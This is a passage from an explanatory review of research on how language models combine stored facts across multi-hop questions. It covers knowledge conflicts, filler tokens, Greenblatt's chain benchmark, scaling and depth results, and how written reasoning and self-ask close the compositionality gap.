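A newer study, *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025), found the same weakness in a reasoning-trained model. It tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 (2025, with reasoning switched on) on yes/no questions about causes. One prompt says that excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables, and asks whether excessive rain improves Timmy's health. The model has to supply the link between vegetables and health from its own knowledge. Accuracy on such questions was 60–75%, against at least 90%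 when the prompt only repeated a link that the model already knew. Corrected for guessing, 60–75% accuracy means that the models worked out only 20–50% of the answers.

Some of these errors are debatable. The question in the prompt uses the word "logically", and a careful reader might deny that rain logically improves a boy's health. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 examples raised its accuracy to about 90%. So few examples are more likely to have shown the model how to interpret the question than to have taught it a new skill.

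### When the prompt contradicts memory

If a prompt says that Paul McCartney sang "Superstition" and asks for the singer's mother, the right answer is Mary, McCartney's mother. The model has to set aside its stored fact about who sang the song but still use its stored fact about McCartney's mother. In Yamin and colleagues' experiments, when the link stated in the prompt contradicted the models' stored facts, accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance, and fine-tuning hardly helped.

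They also trained a small transformer from scratch, in the kind of invented world Wang and colleagues used, until it could combine its stored facts. They then fine-tuned it on questions that came with a changed fact, which could affect the first hop, the second hop, or neither. The network soon learned to repeat whatever entity the changed fact mentioned, which is right when the change affects the second hop. It never learned to ignore irrelevant changes. When questions with changed facts were part of its training from the start, it handled all three kinds almost perfectly.

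Results differ on whether models follow the prompt or their memory when the question needs only the contradicted fact. With a plain instruction, most of the models that Cheng and colleagues tested answered from memory in fewer than 10% of cases. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) contrasts a 2021 study, in which models answered from memory 47% of the time after researchers swapped a name in a passage, with later work in which models followed fluent, coherent counter-evidence 96% of the time. It attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence.

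A model can follow the prompt without combining it with stored facts, though. A model that relies only on the prompt could answer "Paul McCartney" when asked for the singer's mother, much as the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B answered "Latvia" when asked for a language.

Models also can't reliably keep to one source on request. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told models which source to use, and they later added results for GPT-5.2 (December 2025). When GPT-5.2 had to answer from memory alone, it scored 89.2% if the accompanying passage agreed with its memory, 33.7% if the passage contradicted it plausibly and 71.8% if the contradiction was far-fetched. When it had to answer from the passage alone, a far-fetched contradiction lowered its score by about 31 points. Researchers have looked for attention heads (the separate units that make up each layer's attention) that favour the prompt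 or the memory, but according to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), the same head can change which one it favours when the conflict changes slightly.

The facts a model has memorized affect its answers even when the prompt contains all the facts it needs. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced the people, places, dates and numbers in 100 Wikipedia excerpts with invented ones, keeping the text and the questions otherwise the same. All nine models they tested did worse on the invented versions. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 points, and by 7.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026).

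Only 1–3% of the models' wrong answers to reasoning questions matched the answer for the real document, so the models weren't just reciting the original facts. Knowing the subject may help a model keep track of who did what, or unfamiliar names may be harder to process, but this test can't show which explanation is right. In three models that Tighidet and colleagues examined more closely, accuracy was lowest when they had replaced about half of the names and numbers, and it partly recovered when they replaced them all. Documents that mix real and invented facts are apparently harder to reason about than wholly invented ones.

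## Model size, newer models and longer chains

GPT-3's compositionality gap stayed flat as the model grew, and people still cite this as evidence that scale doesn't help models combine facts. But "scale" can mean either more weights within one family of models or a newer model. The GPT-3 result concerns the first, since those models differed mainly in their number of weights. GPT-4 (March 2023) and Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) differ in their training text, their assistant training and much else that their developers keep secret, so if the newer one composes better, the improvement can't be credited to the number of weights alone. Chain length is a separate variable because it is a property of the question rather than the model.

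### More weights, same training text

Results within families of real models are mixed. Among the Llama 3 models, the gap narrowed with size, but not any further at 70 billion weights. In Llama 2, larger models showed signs of the first hop more often, but not signs of the second. The SOCRATES results are inconclusive on this question because almost all of the dataset's cases have a year as the bridge entity.

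Karmim and colleagues trained networks of three sizes from scratch on the same text, which gives experimenters more control. The larger networks did no better on two-hop or three-hop questions about people missing from the composed text.

Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) report in *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* that, past a certain size, their networks could get worse at inferring new facts from old ones. They trained networks built like Llama on knowledge graphs, which are collections of links such as "A is B's father". Some links follow from others. For example, if A is B's father and B is C's father, then A is C's grandfather. They left links like this out of the training and then asked about them, with ten possible answers per question. These questions are harder in one respect than ordinary chain questions, because they mention only "grandfather" and the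 network has to discover which chain of relations the word stands for as well as follow it.

One of the graphs, FB15K-237, contains 310,116 real facts about 14,505 entities. As the networks grew, their errors on the training facts kept falling. Their errors on the unseen facts fell at first and then, if training went on long enough, rose again, so a plot of these errors against network size is U-shaped.

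The proposed cause is overfitting. A large network that sees the same facts many times can fit each one individually, and further training improves its memory of those facts at the expense of the patterns that connect them. Each training step used 1,024 examples, so a run of 10,000 steps would go through all of FB15K-237 about 33 times. If the researchers judged each network by its best point in training instead of its last, larger networks could match the best score, but they didn't need the extra weights to reach it.

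In this study, scaling worsened composition only in networks trained well past their best point, so it doesn't show that larger models compose worse in general. Karmim and colleagues repeat the more general claim that scaling can worsen composition by favouring memorised shortcuts. The U-shape was also clean only when random numbers replaced the names of entities and relations, and it was noisy when facts were written as ordinary sentences. Commercial models learn from sentences, and it isn't clear how close they come to this kind of overfitting, since their training data contains some facts thousands of times and others once.

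The same study offers a formula for how large a network needs to be. It measures the complexity of a graph G by how much uncertainty somebody would face when wandering through it at random:

H(G) = Ne × (log λ + Hr)

In the formula for H(G), Ne is the number of entities, λ measures how quickly the number of possible routes multiplies with each step, and Hr is the uncertainty about which relation the next step will follow. In experiments on invented graphs, the smallest network that reached the best score grew roughly in proportion to H(G), at about 124 weights per bit, or 0.008 bits per weight. The formula's estimate was also close to the best network size for FB15K-237. Earlier work had found that networks can store about 2 bits of knowledge per weight, but the two studies count information differently, so comparing these figures doesn't show how much harder inference is than memory.

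On this account, adding weights helps only until the network is big enough for its facts. In the Llama 3 results, the gap also narrows and then levels off. The similarity may be a coincidence, since nobody has worked out H(G) for the text of the web.

### A set of chains for newer models

The most useful evidence on newer models comes from a set of questions that Greenblatt published in January 2026. Each chain starts with a question whose answer is a whole number, such as an element's atomic number, the age at which someone died, or the number of seats a US state has in the House of Representatives. A template then uses that number to identify something else, such as the element with that atomic number, the state that was that number to join the union, or the winner of a Nobel Prize, an Oscar or the Miss America title in the year 1900 plus the number. Some templates add another lookup, from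 a state to its motto, flower or number of counties, or from a prize winner to a date of birth. If the result is a number, it can be used in another template.

A three-hop question in this style is "What is the motto of the US state that was number (atomic number of krypton) to join the union?" Krypton's atomic number is 36, the 36th state was Nevada, and its motto is "All for Our Country". No chain uses the same type of template twice, which rules out circular questions such as "Which element has atomic number (atomic number of oxygen)?"

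Always guessing the most common answer scores below 5% on these questions. Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) got 99.7% of the single lookups right. When it could reason first, it also got 96.8% of the chains right, and more than 95% at every length. Greenblatt reports the single-lookup check only for Opus 4.5, so older models may get some questions wrong because they don't know the facts.

He tested most models with and without filler tokens, here the numbers from 1 to 300 placed after the question and before the answer.

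| Direct answering | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025), with filler | 60% | 34% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, without filler | 46% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4, without filler | 17% | 5% |
| GPT-4 (2023), best set-up | 9.7% | 3.9% |

No model did much better than chance on four hops. Guessing could also have produced GPT-4's three-hop score, so that score isn't evidence that the model could follow three-hop chains.

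Gemini 3 Pro's two-hop score is about six times that of GPT-4, which came out less than three years earlier. But newer models don't always score higher, and Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4, which is six months older. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of these models, so the table can't show how much size contributed.

The gap between two models can depend on which facts the questions use. Greenblatt made an easier two-hop set from facts he expected to be more familiar, keeping only the templates about elements and the order in which states joined the union. With filler, Opus 4 scored 31% on the original set and 52% on the easier one, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%. Greenblatt tentatively suggests that Gemini is unusually good at recalling who won which award, and the easier set has no questions about awards. If he is right, much of Gemini's lead on the original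 set comes from how readily it recalls certain facts, and less of it from a general ability to combine facts.

### Whether Gemini was really answering directly

Greenblatt wrote the start of Gemini 3 Pro's replies, rejected any that came back with reasoning, and put 20 worked examples in the prompt, each answered immediately. He sent the requests through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models.

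Gemini may sometimes have reasoned without OpenRouter passing the reasoning on. Greenblatt puts the chance that this greatly inflated the scores at a bit less than 10%. He had capped replies at 20 tokens, which leaves little room for hidden steps, and raising the cap a long way made little difference. The four-hop scores are stronger evidence against hidden reasoning. Opus 4.5 got over 95% of these chains right when it could reason, so Gemini should have answered many of them if it had been reasoning too, but it scored near chance.

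The workaround could also have made Gemini look worse than it is. Gemini is trained to reason first, so continuing a reply that someone else started is unusual for it. Greenblatt also marked some correct answers wrong because they included reasoning.

### Why counting to 300 helps

The model doesn't choose the filler, so the filler can't contain a written bridge entity. But the network still computes a vector for each filler token at every layer, and the last token can read those vectors through attention. Repeating the question also gives the network extra tokens, and Greenblatt found that this raised scores about as much as filler did. Two-hop scores rose smoothly as he added more filler or more repeats.

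Filler did not help older models. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler on common question-answering and maths tests than when answering directly. In an earlier post for Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, Greenblatt also found no benefit for models released before 2024, but filler raised Opus 4.5's score on fairly easy competition maths from 45% to 51%. Models seem to have learned to use filler through ordinary training, since no developer is known to have taught them to.

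*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examines how filler tokens affect the internal workings of two large open models. One task used two-hop questions whose second hop is about spelling, such as asking for the last letter of the name of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. Filler raised accuracy on this task from 61% to 70% for DeepSeek V3 and from 69% to 75% for Kimi K2. A simpler test asked the models to add a given number to a recalled one. Rows of dots, the alphabet and counting all worked about equally well there, but scrambled sequences raised accuracy by about ten points less. Filler placed before the question didn't help. Qwen 3 480B, also a large model, gained only four points on the spelling task and nothing on the addition task.

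With filler, the last token attended less to the question and more to the filler, which attended to the question. On sums of two atomic numbers, the logit lens showed the first number at the earliest filler tokens, the second number at later ones, and the total in the top layers just before the answer. When the model got a sum wrong, the logit lens usually still showed both numbers but not the total.

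To test whether the answer depends on these vectors, Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that add the same number to different facts, and copied the network's stored information about the filler tokens from the first question to the second. If the model uses that information, the copy should make the first question's answer more likely. That answer rose from 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and the model gave it in 13% of cases. The model therefore relies on the filler tokens for part of the calculation, but not all of it.

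Lengthening the prompt, with filler or anything else, doesn't give a standard transformer more steps in a row, so the gain on chains is a little surprising. Another of Brauer and colleagues' tasks may help explain it. They gave DeepSeek V3 small systems of equations in which each value depends on the one before. Filler raised its score from 31% to 61%. The intermediate values appeared across the filler tokens in order from lower to higher layers, as they do at the last token without filler. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value instead appeared just before the model wrote it. So filler seems to spread the same single pass over more tokens. This could give the model more attempts at each lookup, and a bridge entity that forms sooner or more clearly would leave more layers for the next fact, but nobody has tested this on chains of stored facts.

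### What each extra hop costs

Greenblatt's scores allow a rough test of how errors build up along a chain. Single lookups are close to perfect, so nearly all the difficulty lies in using the result of one lookup to start the next. A two-hop question requires this once, a three-hop question twice and a four-hop question three times. If each such step succeeded independently, with the same probability q as in a two-hop question, accuracy on k hops would be

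accuracy = q^(k − 1)

The predictions below are arithmetic on Greenblatt's scores and not results that he reports.

| Model | Two hops, measured (q) | Three hops, predicted | Three hops, measured | Four hops, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 36% | 34% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, without filler | 46% | 21% | 18% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 10% | 7% | 3% |
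| Claude Opus 4, without filler | 17% | 3% | 5% | 0.5% |

The predictions for three hops are good, and they help explain why filler nearly doubled Gemini's three-hop score. A rise from 46% to 60% at each step, applied twice, predicts almost exactly that increase, without any special benefit for long chains.

The rule fails at four hops, where it predicted that Gemini 3 Pro with filler would get about 22% right, but the model scored near chance. Only Gemini tests the rule at this length, because the 3% predicted for Opus 4 is too low to tell apart from guessing. The abrupt drop is closer to what we would expect if the model ran out of layers than if it made independent errors, which would lower accuracy gradually as the chain grew. Opus 4.5 also first had trouble at four hops when Greenblatt put all the facts in its prompt, although it still got most of those questions right.

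This result comes from one model at one length, and the agreement at three hops could be partly luck. The four-hop questions also use a different mix of templates. Many of them pass through a prize winner's day of birth or a state's number of counties, which may be harder to use as a starting point than an atomic number. Greenblatt looked through three-hop questions that Gemini got right and wrong and saw no strong pattern, which is weak evidence against the choice of templates being the main cause.

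### Training data and layers for longer chains

Yao and colleagues studied longer chains in networks small enough to train many times. They invented 500 people in five tiers of 100, and gave each person 20 relations, such as instructor or mentor, to randomly chosen people in the next tier up. They trained GPT-2-type networks on all these facts and on questions that combined them, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" They then tested the networks on new combinations of facts that had already appeared in composed questions, the easiest kind of generalisation in the networks trained from scratch.

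The researchers started with 20,000 practice questions, half of all the two-hop questions possible in this world. This brought two-hop accuracy to nearly 100%, but with the same number of practice questions on three and four hops, the networks were only guessing. They then increased the number until accuracy passed 80%.

| Practice questions at which the network succeeded | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
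|---|---|---|---|
| 500 people, 20 relations | 20,000 | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |
| 250 people, 10 relations | 4,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |

Accuracy improved suddenly. In the larger world, it was 6% with a million four-hop practice questions and 100% with two million. The researchers tested widely spaced numbers of questions and none below the starting number, so the thresholds are rough.

Every added hop multiplies the number of possible chains by the number of relations. With 20 relations, one person is the start of 400 two-hop chains, 8,000 three-hop chains and 160,000 four-hop chains. Yao and colleagues tested whether this growth explains why longer chains need more practice questions by allowing only one relation in each of the first two positions of a four-hop question. The network still had to combine four facts, but 20,000 practice questions were now enough, so longer chains need more practice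 mainly because there are more possible chains. The network does generalise, but the number of examples it needs grows very fast with each hop, even though the share of all possible questions it needs falls from a half at two hops to an eighth at four.

A network trained on two-hop questions, then three-hop ones, then four-hop ones learned to answer four-hop questions from 100,000 four-hop examples instead of two million. Mixing the same questions together from the start helped only modestly. In staged training, the layers that do the first lookup have already formed when training moves to harder questions, so the network can build on them.

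The network also needs enough layers. Yao and colleagues trained networks of different depths on the smaller world, with the practice data that had been enough for 12 layers:

| Accuracy | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 31% | 13% | 25% |
| 3 layers | 96% | 55% | 38% |
| 4 layers | 97% | 100% | 83% |
| 5 layers | 100% | 100% | 95% |

A network needed three layers to pass 90% accuracy on two-hop questions, four layers on three-hop questions and five on four-hop questions. In the network trained on four-hop chains, the bridge entities appeared in order at the last token, the first in layer 1 and the later ones in higher layers. Swapping in the vector from a question with a different bridge entity changed the answer only when the swap was made in the layers that handled that hop.

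Yao and colleagues also prove that some growth of this kind is unavoidable. For a network with L layers, H attention heads in each, vectors of d numbers and p bits per number, there are sets of relations for which a k-hop question requires

L ≥ k / (8 × p × d × H)

The proof divides the work between two imagined people, Alice and Bob. Alice has the relations, and Bob has the head entity, which comes last in "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" Tokens can attend only to earlier tokens, so Alice can process her part without Bob. Bob learns about the relations only through what attention brings to the final four tokens of the prompt, which is 4 × H × L vectors of p × d bits each. These bits must be enough to distinguish every function that a chain of k relations can produce. Yao and colleagues construct two relations whose chains of length k produce at least 1.5^k different functions,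 and distinguishing these takes more than k/2 bits. Setting 4LpdH ≥ k/2 gives the formula.

The proof depends on the assumption that the pattern of attention doesn't vary with the head entity, which the paper considers reasonable for this task. The formula is also weak in practice. For the smallest GPT-2, with 12 heads, vectors of 768 numbers and 16 bits per number, its denominator is about 1.2 million, so it wouldn't rule out a single layer for any chain that a person might ask about. The depth experiments are much better evidence that each hop takes about one more layer in these networks.

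In the smaller world, medium and large GPT-2 networks, with up to 770 million weights, needed the same number of practice questions as the smallest network, although the researchers ran each of these tests only once.

These results suggest a second reason for Gemini's collapse at four hops. It may have enough layers for four lookups, but its training data may have had too few four-hop questions for it to learn to chain them. Greenblatt's scores are consistent with either explanation.

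### After January 2026

Greenblatt's percentages describe the models available in January 2026. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues) provides a broader measure that includes slightly later models. It tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on questions from 43 benchmarks and prevented them from reasoning before they answered. For each model it estimated a time horizon, the length of time a person would typically need for a question that the model gets right half the time. GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes. The horizon had doubled about once a year since 2019, roughly half as fast as the horizon for software tasks on which models can write out their reasoning.

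The benchmarks include maths, coding and plain recall, so a three-minute horizon can't be converted into a number of hops. The trend is also uncertain, because the 95% range for the doubling time runs from 167 to 691 days and many of the human times are estimates by Claude Opus 4.7. Direct answering did improve across several kinds of question in the study, so the rising scores on chains are probably part of a general improvement.

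GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) seems to have jumped well ahead of that trend. Early indications are that its horizon without written reasoning is about 30 minutes, ten times GPT-5.5's. At one doubling a year, that increase would have taken more than three years. One researcher suspected that Astra had trained on the test questions, so they wrote 24 new prompts, most of them chains, and ran each one at least 20 times on both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models had to give the answer as their first word, and OpenAI's system reported no reasoning on any attempt. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

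Four of the chains differ only in where they begin. The shortest starts from Belgrade. The model must find the inventor the city's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname and give the element with that atomic number. Each longer chain adds one lookup to the start of the previous one. Starting from the Danube, the model must first find the national capital farthest downstream. Starting from Ulm, it must first find the longest river that runs through the city, and starting from Albert Einstein, it must first find the city where he was born.

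| Chain starts from | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| Einstein | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Adding the step from Ulm to the Danube barely lowered Astra's score, and the difference could easily be chance. Adding the step from Einstein to Ulm cut the score by about two thirds, even though Einstein's birthplace is well known. That looks like Gemini's fall between three and four hops, but further along the chain. Astra got only four of 20 answers right on the longest version, so its true score there could be anywhere from under 10% to about 40%.

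The researcher roughly estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops, even when one or two of the facts are fairly rare, and that Sol can manage two or three. These figures aren't comparable with Greenblatt's, because the researcher used only a few questions and chose and worded each one individually. But they suggest that Astra can handle chains longer than the length at which every model Greenblatt tested in January failed. OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model. The researcher objects that doing more lookups in one pass requires a specific mechanism, and suspects that the mechanism is the reported looping.

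## Written reasoning and self-questioning as a remedy

Even GPT-6 Astra usually failed on the longest chain when it had to answer immediately. A model allowed to write before answering can overcome this limit by writing down the bridge entities one after another.

### What changes once the bridge entity is in the text

Once a model has written that the singer of "Superstition" is Stevie Wonder, his name is part of the input to the next pass, which starts from the first layer. Identifying his mother then requires recalling only one fact, whichever layer stores it.

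Written reasoning also removes the need to practise each fact as a second hop. The standard networks that Zhang and colleagues trained from scratch couldn't use a fact in that position without such practice. When a network writes out its reasoning, it uses every fact the way it learned it, starting from a named entity, and each pass needs only one lookup, however long the chain is.

GPT-4o (2024) combined 92.8% of the SOCRATES facts it knew when it reasoned in writing, and 7.6% when it did not. Yang, Kassner and colleagues suggest a similar reason for this gap. When a transformer reads a name, its lower layers collect facts about the named thing, and higher layers draw on them. A bridge entity that exists only as a pattern in the middle of the network may form too late for the lower layers to collect facts about it, or may not form at all.

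They also tested whether telling the model to reason helps when it can't write. They told Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) to think step by step internally, and pointed out which intermediate fact to find. The model combined the facts in 6.1% of cases, no better than the 8.4% it managed without the instruction and hint.

### One question, three ways to answer it

| Method | What the model writes |
|---|---|
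| Direct answering | Lula. |
| Free written steps | The singer of "Superstition" is Stevie Wonder. Stevie Wonder's mother is Lula. The answer is Lula. |
| Self-ask | Follow-up: Who sang "Superstition"? Intermediate answer: Stevie Wonder. Follow-up: Who is Stevie Wonder's mother? Intermediate answer: Lula. The final answer is Lula. |

When a model writes out its reasoning freely, it decides how to break up the question, and it may skip the bridge entity or name an answer first and justify it afterwards. Self-ask, which Press's team proposed in their paper on GPT-3, gives the model a fixed pattern. The model writes a follow-up question, answers it, and repeats until it can answer the original question. A few worked examples in the prompt show the pattern.

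*The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* compares three established methods of this kind and finds that only self-ask has a published version that runs in a single model call. The other two need several calls, either to fetch documents between steps or to run sub-tasks in separate prompts.

A stricter variant gives each sub-question its own step. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) tests this with questions in several languages. The model first answers a question about the bridge entity. The second prompt contains the second sub-question with that answer filled in. The third shows the model both sub-questions and its answers, then asks the original question. The paper uses this method because models missed up to 18% of the two-hop questions despite having solved both sub-questions.

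### Splitting the question or searching for the facts

Each follow-up in self-ask is a plain question, so a program can pause the model, send the question to a search engine and paste in the result as the intermediate answer. This often raises scores, but the gain may come from splitting the question into parts, from giving the model facts it may never have stored, or from both.

To isolate the effect of splitting a question into parts, researchers have to give the model the same text with and without splitting. *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* did this with 500 questions from each of three reading tests, using a retrieval system that found text containing the answer for 77–91% of them. One prompt asked for the answer directly. Another told the model to break the question into simpler sub-questions, answer each from the text, and combine the answers.

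| Accuracy with the same retrieved text | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024), direct | 67.0% | 31.4% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sub-questions | 75.6% | 52.6% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024), direct | 78.0% | 48.8% | 35.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, sub-questions | 79.8% | 56.4% | 38.2% |

Splitting questions into sub-questions helped the smaller model much more, partly because it answered more often. The 8-billion-weight model declined 52% of the MuSiQue questions when asked directly and 29% when it wrote sub-questions.

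How the question was split also mattered. The researchers' own prompt has the model write the question as a database query before tracing it through the text. This prompt beat self-ask in five of six comparisons, by an average of 6.7 percentage points, and lost the sixth by three points.

Search gives a model knowledge beyond what it has stored. *Hi-Q* (2026), a study of search for composed questions, reports that without documents, GPT-4o-mini (2024) matched the expected answer exactly on only 13.1% of MuSiQue questions, far below its scores with them. GPT-5 (2025) reached 25.0% without documents. When GPT-5 had access to search and rewrote its sub-questions, it often filled in bridge entities that the search had never returned, so a strong model's score with search also reflects its stored knowledge.

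Better reasoning still helps when a model can search. *ReaRAG* (2025) compared two versions of a model with search, one trained on a strong model's reasoning and the other on a weaker model's. The first did 6–12% better on multi-hop questions and 3.5% better on single-hop ones.

### Self-questioning over stored facts

Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, tested nine models on 1,433 questions from six datasets, without search or documents. They asked each question in three ways. The model answered directly, received a list of sub-questions and answered them all in one reply, or answered the sub-questions one at a time in separate calls. In the third version, a program inserted each answer into the next sub-question, and the model saw the original question only at the end.

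The second version is close to self-ask, except that the model doesn't have to write the sub-questions. The researchers checked every split by hand, so a bad split couldn't cause an error. The table gives results for five of the models on MuSiQue and Bamboogle, a small set of two-hop questions by Press's team.

| Accuracy from stored facts | Bamboogle, direct | Bamboogle, one reply | Bamboogle, separate calls | MuSiQue, direct | MuSiQue, one reply | MuSiQue, separate calls |
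|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 21.3% | 39.8% | 48.0% | 9.2% | 16.2% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (2024) | 31.7% | 58.5% | 61.0% | 23.1% | 25.9% | 26.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 45.5% | 72.4% | 68.3% | 24.5% | 34.0% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 85.4% | 87.0% | 86.9% | 47.5% | 52.5% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.1 (2025) | 84.5% | 87.8% | 87.0% | 53.9% | 54.3% | 46.1% |

On Bamboogle, sub-questions raised the scores of the three Llama and Qwen models by 18 to 29 points. They had a much smaller effect on MuSiQue, whose facts are more obscure. On HotpotQA, they changed the scores of the six smaller models by no more than about five points, so a lack of knowledge was probably the main problem there.

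Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 gained almost nothing from sub-questions on Bamboogle. Madhwal and colleagues suspect that such models have internalised the necessary reasoning. A simpler explanation for GPT-5.1 is that the researchers ran it at medium reasoning effort, so it could already work through the steps in writing before giving its "direct" answer, which left little for sub-questions to add. Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons before answering by default. These results are therefore not evidence that the models can combine stored facts without writing.

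Both models did worse on MuSiQue with separate calls than when they answered the whole question, and GPT-5.1 did almost eight points worse. When a call contains only one sub-question, the model can't see the rest of the problem, which might have helped it work out which of two people with the same name was meant, or notice that an earlier answer couldn't be right.

### What writing cannot repair

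Writing out steps doesn't give a model a fact it never stored. Madhwal and colleagues looked at the questions on which GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave one answer directly and another with sub-questions. Both answers were wrong in about 67% of these cases. For example, when asked for the area of the most populous city in Punjab, GPT-5.1 gave 159 square kilometres directly and 1,772 with sub-questions. The dataset's answer was 310. The model correctly identified the city as Lahore but had no reliable figure for its area.

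Reasoning may help a model recall a single fact, but the evidence is limited. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised the score of GPT-OSS-20B (2025) by 1.1 and 1.3 points on two sets of factual questions. The model reasons with or without this instruction, so the comparison measures the effect of the instruction rather than of reasoning itself.

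Sub-questions can at least reveal missing knowledge. A model that knows the facts tends to give the same answer whether it responds directly or works through sub-questions, while invented answers vary. Madhwal and colleagues had models say "I don't know" whenever the two answers conflicted. On Bamboogle, this caught 90% of Llama 3.3 70B's wrong answers, compared with 37% when they asked the model whether it was sure.

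A model can also split the question wrongly. When Qwen2.5 72B wrote the sub-questions itself, Madhwal and colleagues judged 103 of 120 splits (85.8%) valid. Their main results would presumably have been lower if every model had written its own sub-questions.

The first step can also be wrong, and the error then carries into every later step. One HotpotQA question asks when the artist who painted the cover of *The Savage Frontier* was born. With sub-questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro named Keith Parkinson and gave a birth date for him. Larry Elmore painted the cover, so the model answered the second sub-question about the wrong person. Written chains usually fail this way, at least on SOCRATES, where 96% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failures with written reasoning began with a wrong bridge entity.

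Errors of this kind put a ceiling on written chains. If a model recalls each fact with probability p, splits the question correctly with probability s, and never recovers from a mistake, then for k hops

accuracy ≈ s × p^k

If a model splits every question correctly and recalls each fact 95% of the time, it will answer about 86% of three-hop questions correctly (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95), 81% of four-hop questions and 74% of six-hop questions. If it also splits only 85.8% of the questions correctly, its three-hop accuracy falls to about 74%.

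This calculation assumes that recall errors are independent. Three-hop accuracy would be 85% if the errors never fell on the same question and 95% if they always did. Real errors probably cluster, since a model that can't recall an obscure person's employer is less likely to recall their birthplace. A model can also correct an earlier mistake, or reach the right answer from a wrong bridge, for instance when it names the wrong artist but both artists come from the same country.

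High recall makes high accuracy on chains of facts possible but doesn't guarantee it. Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) got 99.7% of Greenblatt's single lookups right, which implies about 99% on three hops if recall were the only source of error. With written reasoning, it got 96.8% of his chains right, so about two percentage points of its errors came from something other than recall.

### Is the gap only a matter of format?

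If a model that knows both facts combines them once it is allowed to write, the compositionality gap may exist only because testers forbid writing. Good evidence supports this. Yang, Kassner and colleagues found almost no cases in which a model combined the facts directly but failed with written reasoning. Models that failed directly therefore usually had the facts and understood the question.

But format alone can't explain why some bridge entities are so much easier than others. Every SOCRATES question had the same instruction to fill in the blank at once, yet GPT-4o combined the facts for most questions whose bridge entity was a country and for very few whose bridge entity was a year. With written reasoning, models did about equally well on both kinds of question.

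Balesni and colleagues' experiment with invented couples is a stronger objection. The models combined those facts only when they reasoned in writing, even after plenty of practice at answering such questions directly. They had no way to get from one fact to the other within a single pass, and writing let them do it over several.

Writing out the reasoning closes most of the gap for facts the model knows, which is enough for someone who only wants a correct answer. The distinction between silent and written reasoning matters mainly to people who need to know how much a model can work out without writing.

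### Whether the model uses the bridge it writes

A correct written chain doesn't prove that the model used it. Asked for the mother of the singer of "Superstition", a model might write that the singer is Stevie Wonder and then produce "Lula" from a direct association with the song title. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* reports that models can answer a two-hop question correctly without answering its sub-questions correctly, which suggests that they sometimes reach the answer in another way.

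One test is to change the written bridge. If the text says that Paul McCartney sang "Superstition" and the model then answers "Mary", its second lookup started from the written name. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, ran this kind of test on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B (both 2025). They wrote 250 questions of two to six hops about entities with nonsense names and put all the facts in the prompt. The models had to state each intermediate entity as a numbered step. For each step, the researchers prepared a substitute entity that would lead to a different, known answer.

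They then made the change in two ways. In the first, they replaced the entity in the model's written text and let the model continue. In the second, they left the text alone and replaced the vectors at the entity's tokens with vectors from a run in which the model had written the other entity. They counted a change as successful only if the final answer became the predicted one, since any large disturbance can make an answer wrong.

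| Share of changes that produced the predicted answer | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the entity in the text | 88.2% | 67.6% |
| Patching its vectors, at a middle layer | 76.9% | 54.8% |

Patching the same vectors into a random place in Qwen3-4B's text produced the predicted answer only 11.3% of the time, and patching them in after the model had answered never did. Even changing the original fact in the prompt produced the predicted answer only 83% of the time, so patching's 76.9% success rate is close to the most it could achieve.

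In Qwen3-4B, patching worked in the early and middle layers but stopped working by layer 20 of 36. This suggests that the model reads the written name into later tokens early in the network, with many layers left to use it, which fits the explanation of why writing helps.

The smaller model relied less on its steps as chains got longer. Its success rate under patching fell from 68.4% at two hops to 29.7% at six, while the larger model's stayed between 75% and 79%. The researchers tested the smaller model only on the 120 of 250 questions that it answered correctly in the required format.

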